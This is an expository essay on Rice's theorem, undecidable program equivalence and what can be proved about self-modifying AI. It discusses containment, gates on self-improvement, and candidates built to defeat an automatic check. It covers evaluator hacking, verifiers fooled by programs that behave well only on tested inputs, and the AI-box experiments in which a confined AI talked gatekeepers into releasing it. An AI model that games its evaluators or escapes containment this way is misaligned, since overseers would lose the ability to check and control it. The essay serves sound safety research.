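# Undecidability of program equivalence and the verification of self-modifying AI

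## Program equivalence and Rice's theorem

If an AI system replaces part of its own code, can anyone check that the new program still does what the old one did?

Computability theory, which studies what algorithms can and cannot do, has included a proof since the 1950s that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. Some authors infer that nobody can ever verify an AI's changes to itself. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the theorem covers.

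### Code and function

A program is a finite text that, when run on an input, either halts with an output or runs forever. The partial function it computes assigns an output to each input on which the program halts and is undefined on the others. By convention, the inputs and outputs are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which can encode any text, image or program.

Two programs are equivalent if they compute the same partial function. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. For n = 100, the first performs about a hundred additions and the second performs three arithmetic operations, and both output 5050. The programs are equivalent because their outputs match for every positive integer n, even though their code and speed differ.

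A semantic property of a program depends only on the function the program computes. "Outputs 0 on every input" is semantic because if one program has this property, so does every equivalent program. "Contains a loop" is a syntactic property. It can be checked by reading the code, and only one of the two summing programs has it. "Halts within five steps on input 3" is neither semantic nor syntactic. Equivalent programs can differ in this property too, but checking it requires running the program for five steps.

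### The halting problem

A question about programs is decidable if one algorithm halts with the right answer in every case. The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program p halts on a given input n, which is called the halting problem.

The usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm H could always correctly tell whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then use H to build a program q that takes a program p as input and runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own code. If H answers yes, q loops forever; if H answers no, q halts. When q runs on its own code, it halts exactly if it does not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

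Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis coined the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that it is undecidable whether a program will ever print a given symbol, and this problem translates easily into the halting problem.

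If p halts on n, running it will eventually show this. The halting pairs of program and input are therefore enumerable, meaning that an algorithm can list them all. It can run all programs on all inputs in rotation, a few more steps each round, and list each pair that halts. But it may never confirm that a given pair does not halt. The non-halting pairs are not enumerable. If they were, one could decide halting by generating both lists side by side until a given pair appeared on one of them.

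### Rice's theorem

A semantic property is trivial if every program has it or no program has it. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, expressed it in terms of sets whose members an algorithm can list: "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". The modern version about programs is equivalent.

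The proof turns any algorithm for a semantic property into an algorithm for halting. Suppose an algorithm D decides some non-trivial semantic property. Consider a program that never halts on any input, and assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, work with the opposite property, which D decides just as well.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program b has it. Now take any program M and input w, and write this program t:

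```
t(n):  run M on w and discard the result
       run b on n and output its result
```

If M halts on w, then t goes on to do whatever b does, which makes it equivalent to b, so it has the property. If M does not halt on w, then t never gets past its first line, which makes it equivalent to the program that never halts, so it lacks the property. Applying D to the text of t, without running t, would therefore determine whether M halts on w. Since no algorithm decides halting, D cannot exist.

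Rice's theorem implies that program equivalence is undecidable. For any program q, computing the same function as q is a semantic property. It is non-trivial because q has it and any program for a different function lacks it. So no algorithm can decide which programs are equivalent to q. An algorithm that decided equivalence for all pairs of programs would also decide it for pairs that include q, so no such algorithm exists.

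A direct reduction from the halting problem shows that program equivalence is undecidable even when one of the two programs is a single line. Given a machine M and an input w, we can construct a program P that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and then outputs 0. P is equivalent to the one-line program that always outputs 0 exactly when M halts on w. A procedure that could decide this equivalence for every M and w would therefore solve the halting problem.

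A designer who improves an AI usually wants some of its behaviour to change, and cares only that the new program keeps some stated property of the old one. Checking this weaker requirement is also undecidable if the property is semantic and non-trivial, such as "never outputs 1", because Rice's theorem applies to it directly.

Tolerating errors in one direction does not help much either. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) proves a stronger form of Rice's theorem that applies to a check that always halts and accepts every program equivalent to q, but also accepts some others by mistake. The result implies that, for every computable function, such a check accepts at least one program that computes it.

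To see why, suppose the check rejected all programs for some function g. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own code as data. So one can write a program e that runs the check on its own code, then computes g if the check accepts and behaves like q if the check rejects. If the check accepts e, then e computes g, which contradicts the assumption that the check rejects all programs for g. If the check rejects e, then e is equivalent to q, which contradicts the assumption that the check accepts every program equivalent to q.

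Baldan and colleagues also extended Rice's theorem beyond semantic properties. A program's running time depends on its code, not only on the function it computes, but the theorem's conclusion still holds: on a suitable model of computation, no algorithm can decide whether a program's running time stays within a constant multiple of n log n.

All these results concern arbitrary programs in a general-purpose language. For some restricted classes of programs, an algorithm does decide equivalence.

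### Why equivalence is harder than halting

The reduction through P shows that equivalence is at least as hard as halting. In fact it is strictly harder. Take any program p and write:

```
T(n):  run p on n and discard the result
       output 0
```

T is equivalent to the constant-0 program only if p halts on every input. Proving this one equivalence therefore requires proving that p halts on infinitely many inputs.

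No algorithm can even list all the pairs of equivalent programs. Suppose one could. A program that runs p on its input and then outputs 0 is equivalent to the constant-0 program exactly when p halts on every input. The algorithm could therefore be used to produce a list p₀, p₁, p₂, … of all programs that halt on every input. Now define a program d that, on input n, runs pₙ on n and adds 1 to the result. Since d halts on every input, it must be some pₖ on the list. But then the output of d on input k would be one more than itself, which is a contradiction.

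Halting can be confirmed by running the program and waiting, but no procedure can confirm every case of equivalence. The inequivalent pairs are not enumerable either. P is not equivalent to the constant-0 program exactly when M never halts on w, so a list of all inequivalent pairs would yield a list of all non-halting cases.

Equivalence is slightly easier to handle when both programs are known to halt on every input, because running them on 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal any difference. This search cannot confirm that they are equivalent, since it never finishes if they are. For any machine M and input w, there is a program that, on input n, runs M on w for n steps and outputs 1 if M has halted by then, and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it is equivalent to the constant-0 program exactly when M never halts on w. A program that listed all true equivalences between always-halting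 programs could therefore be used to list all the non-halting cases, which is impossible.

Logicians measure this kind of difficulty by the form of the statement to be settled. "p halts on n" means that there is a number s such that p halts on n within s steps, which anyone can check for a given s by running p. "p is equivalent to the constant-0 program" means that for every n there is an s such that p, run on n, outputs 0 within s steps. This statement adds "for every" in front of "there is". General equivalence has the same form. For every n and s, if either program halts on n within s steps, there is a t such that the other halts on n within t steps with the same output. Problems of the form "for every … there is …", followed by a checkable condition, make up the class Π⁰₂ (read "pi-zero-two").

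Equivalence is complete for this class, which means every problem in the class can be translated into it. For any checkable condition R(n, k), we can write a program that, on input n, tries k = 0, 1, 2, … until R(n, k) holds and then outputs 0. This program is equivalent to the constant-0 program exactly when every n has some k for which R(n, k) holds. So even a device that could settle every halting question could not decide equivalence.

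Turing's central problem in 1936 was of this harder kind. He called a program circle-free if it prints infinitely many binary digits, and proved that no algorithm can decide which programs are circle-free. Hamkins and Nenu note that this problem is strictly harder than the halting problem. It can also be restated as a question about equivalence, because the program that, on input n, runs e until it has printed n digits and then outputs 0 is equivalent to the constant-0 program exactly if e is circle-free.

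The same facts limit what people can prove about programs. In any formal proof system, an algorithm can check whether a text is a valid proof. Another algorithm can therefore enumerate the provable equivalences by checking all texts in order of length. Since the true equivalences are not enumerable, a sound system, which here means one that proves no false equivalences, cannot prove every true one.

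For each consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example of a true program equivalence that the system cannot prove. The example uses a program that outputs 1 on input n if n encodes a proof of a contradiction in the system, and 0 otherwise. This program is equivalent to the constant-0 program exactly if the system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this equivalence. A stronger system may well prove it but will be unable to prove other equivalences.

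### A single pair that a proof settled

Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions. For any one pair of programs, the question of whether they are equivalent has a yes or no answer, so one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" or "print no", is correct, though it may be hard to find out which. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides equivalence for every pair, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular pair.

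A good test case comes from the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, showed that the hypothesis holds exactly if every whole number n > 1 satisfies

σ(n) < Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ).

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds.

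Let both programs take whole numbers above 1 as input. Program A always returns 0. Program B adds up the divisors of n and computes the right side to more and more decimal places until it is clear which side is larger. It then returns 1 if n violates the inequality and 0 otherwise. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the inequality is strict for every n > 1, so B always halts and returns 0. If the hypothesis is false, the bounds in Lagarias's proof show that the left side is strictly larger for infinitely many n, and B returns 1 for each of them. The two programs are therefore equivalent if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

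Testing could not have established this. Lagarias's proof includes a computer check of every n up to 5040, and he notes that any violations would be very sparse and involve very large n. B would therefore have returned 0 in any practical test, whether or not the hypothesis was true.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code,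 two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof.

Joachim Breitner developed one of those programs. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he calls the result an "AI-written proof" and describes his checker as formally verified. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the checker comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

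Together with Lagarias's theorem, this proves that A and B are equivalent. The proof required new mathematics about the zeta function, and it gives no method for checking whether an unrelated pair of programs is equivalent.

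## The argument that an AI's changes to itself cannot be verified

An AI that rewrites itself replaces one program with another. Its designers would like a proof that the new program keeps the old one's goals, or at least the behaviour they care about. The argument that they can never have such a proof runs as follows:

1. The AI and its successor are programs.
2. To keep the AI's goals or behaviour, the successor must have some non-trivial semantic property, or be equivalent to the old program.
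3. No algorithm decides non-trivial semantic properties or equivalence.
4. So nobody can verify the change.

Few people dispute that an AI is a program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, derives this from physics, arguing that an intelligent machine is a physical system and that, as far as physicists know, physical systems can compute only what a Turing machine can. The disputes are about what it means for an AI to keep a goal and whether the argument's conclusion follows.

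### What the new program has to keep

Equivalence is the right requirement for pure optimisation, where the new program should give the same outputs using less time or memory. But most hopes and fears about self-modification concern larger changes. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also get better at improving themselves, and that may replace their original algorithm with a completely different one several times. Such a successor is meant to behave differently from the original, so the two would usually not be equivalent.

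A stronger version of a chess program must choose a different move in at least one position, so it cannot be equivalent to the old version. But its users still want it to output a legal move whenever there is one. By Rice's theorem, whether a program preserves this property is also undecidable in general, but it can be easy to prove for a given program. If the program lists the legal moves, ranks them for at most a fixed number of steps, and outputs the top one, the proof has to cover only the code that makes the list, stops the ranking, and picks the move. The ranking method can change completely without affecting the proof.

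It is less clear whether Rice's theorem applies to a program's goals than to its moves. Two equivalent programs give the same outputs, but they may not have the same goals. One might plan ahead while the other looks up the same answers in a table. If only the planner has goals, then having a goal depends on how a program works, and Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of that kind.

Fox raises the same point about containment. Fox calls a machine contained if it leaks no dangerous information, either in its output or while it runs. Let M be a contained machine, and let N be a machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then does what M does. M and N are equivalent, but anyone watching N's tape can read the secret. Containment in this sense is therefore not a semantic property, so its undecidability does not follow from Rice's theorem alone.

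This objection removes one proof of undecidability but doesn't show that anything is decidable. Properties that depend on how a program works can also be undecidable, as the theorem of Baldan and colleagues about running times shows. Fox expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of a series of chat experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked the human gatekeeper into releasing him in three cases out of five. Those results are evidence that containment can fail, but whether an algorithm can decide which machines are contained is a separate question.

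A designer could also choose a property that is easy to check. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its encoded goals, must stay unchanged from one generation to the next. An algorithm can check whether they have changed by comparing the old and new text. But the rest of the new program might no longer use the stored goals, and then the check would pass even though the behaviour had changed. Most safety purposes depend on what the program does, so this check does not answer the argument from Rice's theorem.

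### No algorithm for all programs, and no proof for this one

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, so it does not support the argument's conclusion that a particular change to a particular program cannot be verified.

Commenters argued over this step under *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. A reader had asked how likely it was that a system based on OpenCog, an open-source project that combines narrow AI techniques in the hope of building general AI, could rapidly improve itself. One commenter thought such a system could make narrow improvements by writing formal specifications for a few of its components and optimising those, but could not strengthen its core logic. The commenter argued that, because of Rice's theorem, proving that the optimised program did the same task as the original "would be impossible".

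Another commenter replied that the undecidability results imply only that some safe optimisations have no proof of safety, not that most are hard to prove safe. Like human programmers, software could look for a promising optimisation, try to prove it safe, and move on to another if the proof takes too long. The first commenter objected that this would require a good sense of probability and expected value. The second suggested that a fairly simple random search might be enough, combined with a theorem prover with a fixed time limit and a benchmark to measure the gains. The second commenter did not predict that this would work, and claimed only that undecidability did not seem to be the basic obstacle.

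The reply is right about the logic. A system that adopts only changes with valid proofs does not have to decide every case. It loses an improvement when it rejects a safe change it could not prove, but it does not adopt unsafe ones. Rice's theorem does not determine how many useful changes such a system would find, which is a practical question.

Fox makes the same distinction with an example from complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the problem it solves is in NP, but computer scientists have proved that many particular problems are. In another example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 showed that the two programs built from Lagarias's inequality are equivalent.

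Yampolskiy applies Rice's theorem more narrowly than the general argument does. He considers a search, modelled on a method of Leonid Levin's, through all possible programs up to some length for one that provably improves on the current program. He objects that nobody can test an arbitrarily chosen program for a non-trivial property such as being very intelligent, but grants that programs designed for a specific goal avoid this problem.

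Rice's theorem is a limited obstacle even for the search, which can accept only programs with a proof of improvement and skip the rest. The theorem implies only that the search will miss some good programs. The greater difficulty, which Yampolskiy also mentions, is that there are far too many programs to go through.

Verifying changes to purpose-built programs raises other problems. If one version of an AI is better at chess and another is better at poker, someone has to decide which counts as the improvement before anyone can prove that a change is one. A proof also applies only to the code it was written for, so each change requires a new proof. Yampolskiy suspects that re-proving slightly modified code may be easier than proving the safety of an entirely new program.

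### Machines that can run any program

One way to defend the argument is to claim that a sufficiently capable AI amounts to an arbitrary program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, take this route. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. To show that no algorithm can decide which actions are harmful, they describe a program that takes a machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then does something harmful:

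```
HaltHarm(T, I):  run T on I
                 harm humans
```

HaltHarm causes harm exactly if T halts on I. An algorithm that could always predict harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

This proof is more robust than the general argument in one respect. The objection that designers care about particular programs does not defeat it, because HaltHarm is a single fixed program and only its input varies. But a designer would not need to predict what HaltHarm does on each input, because it is easy to prove that it causes harm on some inputs, which is reason enough never to run it.

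Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to a superintelligence by assuming that it must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They acknowledge that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable, but argue that the techniques of formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, work only for highly restricted programs. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose language and the state of the world as its input.

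The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the following month. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and they can write code that makes this easier. CSER also challenged the assumption that a superintelligence may run anything, replying that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that people have reasons for the procedures they carry out and do not pick them at random.

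The defence fails even for a machine that does run arbitrary programs. Consider this one:

```
U(T, I):  run T on I and call its output r
          output the smaller of r and 10
```

U can simulate every Turing machine, and it returns any yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0, unchanged. No algorithm can decide, for every input, whether U halts. But U never outputs a number above 10, and we can prove this by reading its last line. So the ability to run any program makes some questions about a machine undecidable but leaves others easy to answer. The same applies to a program written in a language that includes a harmful operation, where the question is whether the program ever reaches that operation.

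Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, in practice, anyone judging whether a machine is harmful must accept an error rate that can be made arbitrarily small but never zero. That holds for a method that must give a verdict on every machine, but one that may answer "don't know" can avoid all wrong verdicts.

CSER objected to the claim that mathematics makes it impossible to predict what advanced AI will do. It did not claim that prediction would be easy. Complex programs can have unintended consequences, which CSER called a great potential source of risk.

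### Whether a property survives the next change

Self-modification seems to bring the difficulty back, because an AI that runs no arbitrary programs today might rewrite itself into one that does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses this idea to build the most developed recent version of the argument.

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a transition operator Φ, an algorithm that takes the text of any program x and always returns the text of a program Φ(x), its successor. Starting from a program x₀, repeated use of Φ gives a sequence x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁) and so on. The theorem concerns a semantic property P, such as a safety property, and makes these assumptions:

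- Equivalent programs have equivalent successors.
- A program that never halts on any input lacks P, and so does its successor.
- Some program q has P, but its successor Φ(q) lacks it.

Let PRESERVE be the set of programs x such that x and Φ(x) either both have P or both lack it. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to PRESERVE.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to PRESERVE itself. Whether x has P depends only on the function x computes, and by the first assumption, the same is true of whether Φ(x) has P. Belonging to PRESERVE is therefore a semantic property. It is also non-trivial, because some programs belong to PRESERVE and others do not. The program that never halts belongs because it lacks P before and after the change, and q does not belong because it loses P. By Rice's theorem, PRESERVE is undecidable.

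The theorem is correct. Gumbau Mezquita draws two further conclusions from it: that no algorithm can take a program known to have P and decide whether its successor will have P, and that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose function has eventually stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita considers such a system narrow and no longer general, and so concludes that no AI can be both general and certifiably safe forever. Gumbau Mezquita adds that this does not mean self-modifying systems are unsafe, only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that they will remain safe.

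The conclusion about a single step already fails for an example that Gumbau Mezquita gives to show that the theorem's assumptions can be met. In this example, P is "halts on every input", and Φ turns every program into one that halts on no input other than 0, so no successor has P. For any program known to have P, an algorithm that always answers "the successor will lose it" is therefore correct. PRESERVE is still undecidable, but only because it consists of all the programs that lack P, and no algorithm can decide which programs those are. The conclusion assumes that someone has already determined whether the original program has P.

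### A system that keeps changing and stays certified

A small example shows that the conclusion about lasting certification does not follow either. Let P be the property "halts on every input with an output of at most 10". Let Φ turn any program, here called old, into this one:

```
new(n):  run old on 1, 2, 3, … in turn,
         until it outputs 0 on some number m
         output the smaller of 10 and n mod (m + 1)
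```

Here n mod (m + 1) is the remainder when n is divided by m + 1. Φ itself always halts, because it only writes this text with the code of old inserted. The new program searches for m when it runs, and that search may never end.

All the theorem's assumptions hold. The new program's outputs depend only on the function that old computes, so equivalent programs have equivalent successors. If old never halts, neither does new, and both lack P. The program that outputs 1 on every input has P, but its successor lacks P because it searches forever for an output of 0. PRESERVE is therefore undecidable for this choice of P and Φ.

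Now start from the program that outputs 0 on every input. The first few versions are:

| Version | Outputs on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | First m ≥ 1 with output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| x₃ | 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 | 4 |

We can prove by induction that every version xₜ halts on every input n and outputs the smaller of 10 and n mod (t + 1). This is true for x₀, since every number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 1. Suppose it is true for xₜ. Then xₜ outputs 0 exactly on the multiples of t + 1, and the smallest positive one is t + 1. So the search in the next version ends with m = t + 1, and that version halts on every input n and outputs the smaller of 10 and n mod (t + 2).

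It follows that every version has P and that the function never stops changing. On input t + 1, version xₜ outputs 0, while every later version outputs something greater than 0, so no two versions are equivalent. A single proof of a few lines, available before the first change, shows that they all have P.

Gumbau Mezquita's derivation wrongly assumes that certifying the programs in one sequence requires an algorithm for PRESERVE. Such an algorithm would have to answer correctly for every program, including those the system will never become. The sequence from x₀ contains only some programs, and the answer for each of them is yes.

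The same mistake affects Gumbau Mezquita's claim that a chain of certificates, one for each version, never adds up to a certificate for the whole sequence. Induction can combine them, using a stronger property that implies P and that every change preserves. P itself is not enough in the example, because the program that always outputs 1 has P but its successor does not. The property "outputs the smaller of 10 and n mod k, for some k ≥ 1" works, because whenever a program has it, so does its successor.

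The proof for the sequence from x₀ is valid even though no algorithm can decide, for every program known to have P, whether its successor under this Φ also has P. For any machine M and input w, consider the program that outputs 0 on n if M halts on w within n steps, and 1 otherwise. This program has P, and its successor has P if and only if M halts on w, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

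A program that computes remainders is nothing like a general AI, and a proof about a real system would be far harder to find. But the derivation assumes no generality beyond the theorem's assumptions, which the example satisfies. A defender of the conclusion would need a further argument that a general AI's changes cannot follow any provable pattern.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first. To audit a general AI, the supervisor would have to be general too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself and has to represent everything the supervised system might do. But a program that never modifies itself can check a formal proof, and checking the induction above does not require running any of the versions.

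A related theorem of Gumbau Mezquita's, about testing, is more of a warning for practice. If a verifier checks only a system's outputs on finitely many inputs at each stage, and passes every system that gets those right, then some sequence of programs passes at every stage while violating the required property throughout. Each version behaves well on the inputs that the verifier will check and badly on all others. The theorem applies to verifiers that judge a program by samples of its behaviour, whereas a proof about the code can cover every input.

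Gumbau Mezquita describes ways to avoid the theorem or work within it. Designers can limit Φ to a small set of permitted changes so that the theorem's assumptions no longer hold, but this somewhat reduces the AI's capacity for self-improvement. They can instead require the AI to prove that an action is safe before taking it, but the AI must then forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

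## What an automatic check on proposed changes can guarantee

Developers who let an AI agent rewrite its own code or prompts usually put an automatic check between the proposal and the running system. The check may be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) or another AI that reviews the change. A check that always halts and either accepts or rejects the change is called a gate. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied what a gate can guarantee when it has to judge arbitrary programs, and what it can guarantee under time limits.

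The gate receives the current program p and a candidate q. A program's true score J measures how good it really is, and there may be no algorithm that computes it. The candidate is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts every improvement. Either guarantee is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

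### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser and colleagues consider a simple score J(p), which is 1 if program p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Even for this score, no gate is both sound and complete.

The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem to build a program that runs the gate on its own code. In full, the theorem states that for every algorithm f that turns program texts into program texts, some program e is equivalent to f(e). To construct e, let D(x) be the text of the following program, which anyone can write down for any x, whether or not x halts:

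```
on input n:  run x on the text of x and call the output y
             run y on n and output the result
```

Let v be a program that, given x, outputs f(D(x)), and let e be D(v). When e runs, it first runs v on the text of v, which outputs f(D(v)) = f(e). It then does whatever f(e) does, so e and f(e) are equivalent.

Now suppose that some gate V is both sound and complete. Let p be the program that always outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Let f turn any program e into one that runs V on the pair (p, e) and outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that behaves like this:

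```
q(n):  run V on (p, q)
       if V accepts, output 0
       if V rejects, output 1
```

V always halts, so it either accepts or rejects q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

Rice's theorem implies that no gate accepts exactly the changes that preserve a non-trivial semantic property. For any given gate, the same construction gives a candidate that the gate classifies wrongly. The candidate behaves like a program without the property if the gate accepts it, and like the current program, which has the property, if the gate rejects it.

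Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, once the current program is fixed, this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate, q, that defeats the gate. They see q as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, where a system optimises what its evaluator measures instead of what the designer wants. The parallel is loose, because evaluator hacking usually exploits a difference between the measured score and the real goal, while q defeats even a gate that tests for exactly the right goal.

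### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues also prove that no search algorithm can be guaranteed to find an improvement whenever the system proposes at least one, even if the algorithm can read the code of the program generating the proposals. Such a guarantee would have been enough for a developer who doesn't need a verdict on every candidate.

A generator can propose a program q first and only copies of p after that. When q runs, it runs the search algorithm on this generator, then outputs 0 if the algorithm picked q and 1 if it did not. (The recursion theorem again lets the generator use its own code.) If the algorithm picks q, it has picked a program that scores 0. If it does not, q is the only improvement proposed, and the algorithm has missed it.

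Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. Since it halts on every sequence of flips, it can use only finitely many sequences on a given pair of programs. A deterministic algorithm could try them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That algorithm would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

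Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to build, but q still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because each accepted or rejected proposal helps the proposer predict the gate's next decision. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human, since it is not an algorithm in their sense, but this doesn't show that human reviewers would do better.

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check can be right about all programs and all ways of generating them. They do not conclude that self-improvement is impossible, that useful checks cannot exist in restricted settings, or that any particular system is broken.

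### A time limit, and what it hides

The difficulty disappears if the check only has to determine what a program does within a fixed time. Let a program's measured score be 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals and the time allowed for generating each one are also fixed, an algorithm can run every candidate for T steps and return the first whose measured score beats the current program's. This algorithm always halts, returns only candidates that raise the measured score, and finds one if the generator produces any within the limits.

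The program q is no longer a counterexample under this score. To run the gate, q would have to run a procedure that itself runs q for T steps, so q cannot finish in time. Its measured score is therefore 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. But q does output 1 after the deadline, so the gate has still rejected a true improvement.

An automatic check can be right about the measured score every time while the true score steadily falls. Moser and colleagues show this with a chain of programs, illustrated here with ten tasks numbered 0 to 9. The true score counts the tasks on which a program eventually outputs 1, and the measured score counts those on which it outputs 1 within T steps. Version i solves tasks 0 to i − 1 immediately, fails the last i tasks, and solves the tasks in between after idling for T + 1 steps.

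| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five changes because each raises the measured score by one, but each also lowers the true score by one. None of the changes is designed to trick the gate. A stricter rule that rejected any change that failed a task the old version passed would not help, because every task solved within the time limit stays solved. The lost tasks are all ones that the old version solved after the time limit, which the gate does not count.

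Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally rerunning the tests with a longer time limit, which would expose the decline. No one yet knows how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

### Accepting only changes that come with proofs

A gate can be sound if it doesn't have to be complete, that is, if it may reject some good changes. Such a gate accepts a change only if the proposer supplies a formal proof that the change is an improvement or preserves the required property. Because the gate only has to check the steps of the proof it is given, it always halts. If the axioms are true and the rules of inference are valid, it never accepts a bad change.

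This also deals with the candidate that does the opposite of what the gate decides. Suppose q runs the gate on itself together with some fixed proof, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. A sound gate rejects that proof, so q outputs 1. The record of this run is a new proof that q outputs 1, and the gate can accept q when given this new proof.

A check that accepts only provable improvements misses infinitely many others, as Moser and colleagues prove. The provable improvements are enumerable, like the provable equivalences, but the true improvements are not, because an old program may score 0 by never halting. If only finitely many true improvements lacked a proof, adding them to the list of provable ones would give a complete list, which is impossible.

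With this score, the gap comes entirely from the difficulty of proving what the old program scores. Once someone has proved that the old program scores 0, any improvement can be proved by recording the run in which the new program outputs 1. A property about every input, such as "never outputs 1", leaves a gap even when the old program is well understood, just as every sound proof system fails to prove some true equivalences.

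The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a system that starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment as far as the designer can characterise it, and a utility function such as the expected sum of future rewards. The searcher generates pairs consisting of a rewriting program and a proof. The machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace any of the software including the searcher, only when it has a proof that

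utility of switching at time t > utility of not switching at time t.

If the system doesn't switch, its current code keeps searching for better rewrites. The proof therefore has to show that rewriting now yields higher utility than continuing to search. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the utility function and the initial searcher. A variant that replaces > with ≥ allows any rewrite that provably does not lower utility.

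Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. An axiom that misdescribes the hardware could let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The proof also covers only the utility function as written, so if that function were badly chosen, the machine would get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Even with unlimited resources, the machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove from its axioms. Schmidhuber considers whether Rice's theorem limits it to trivial improvements. He replies that the theorem's infinite domains hardly matter to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some proofs may also be easy, because the machine does not have to calculate the utility of either choice to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the effort.

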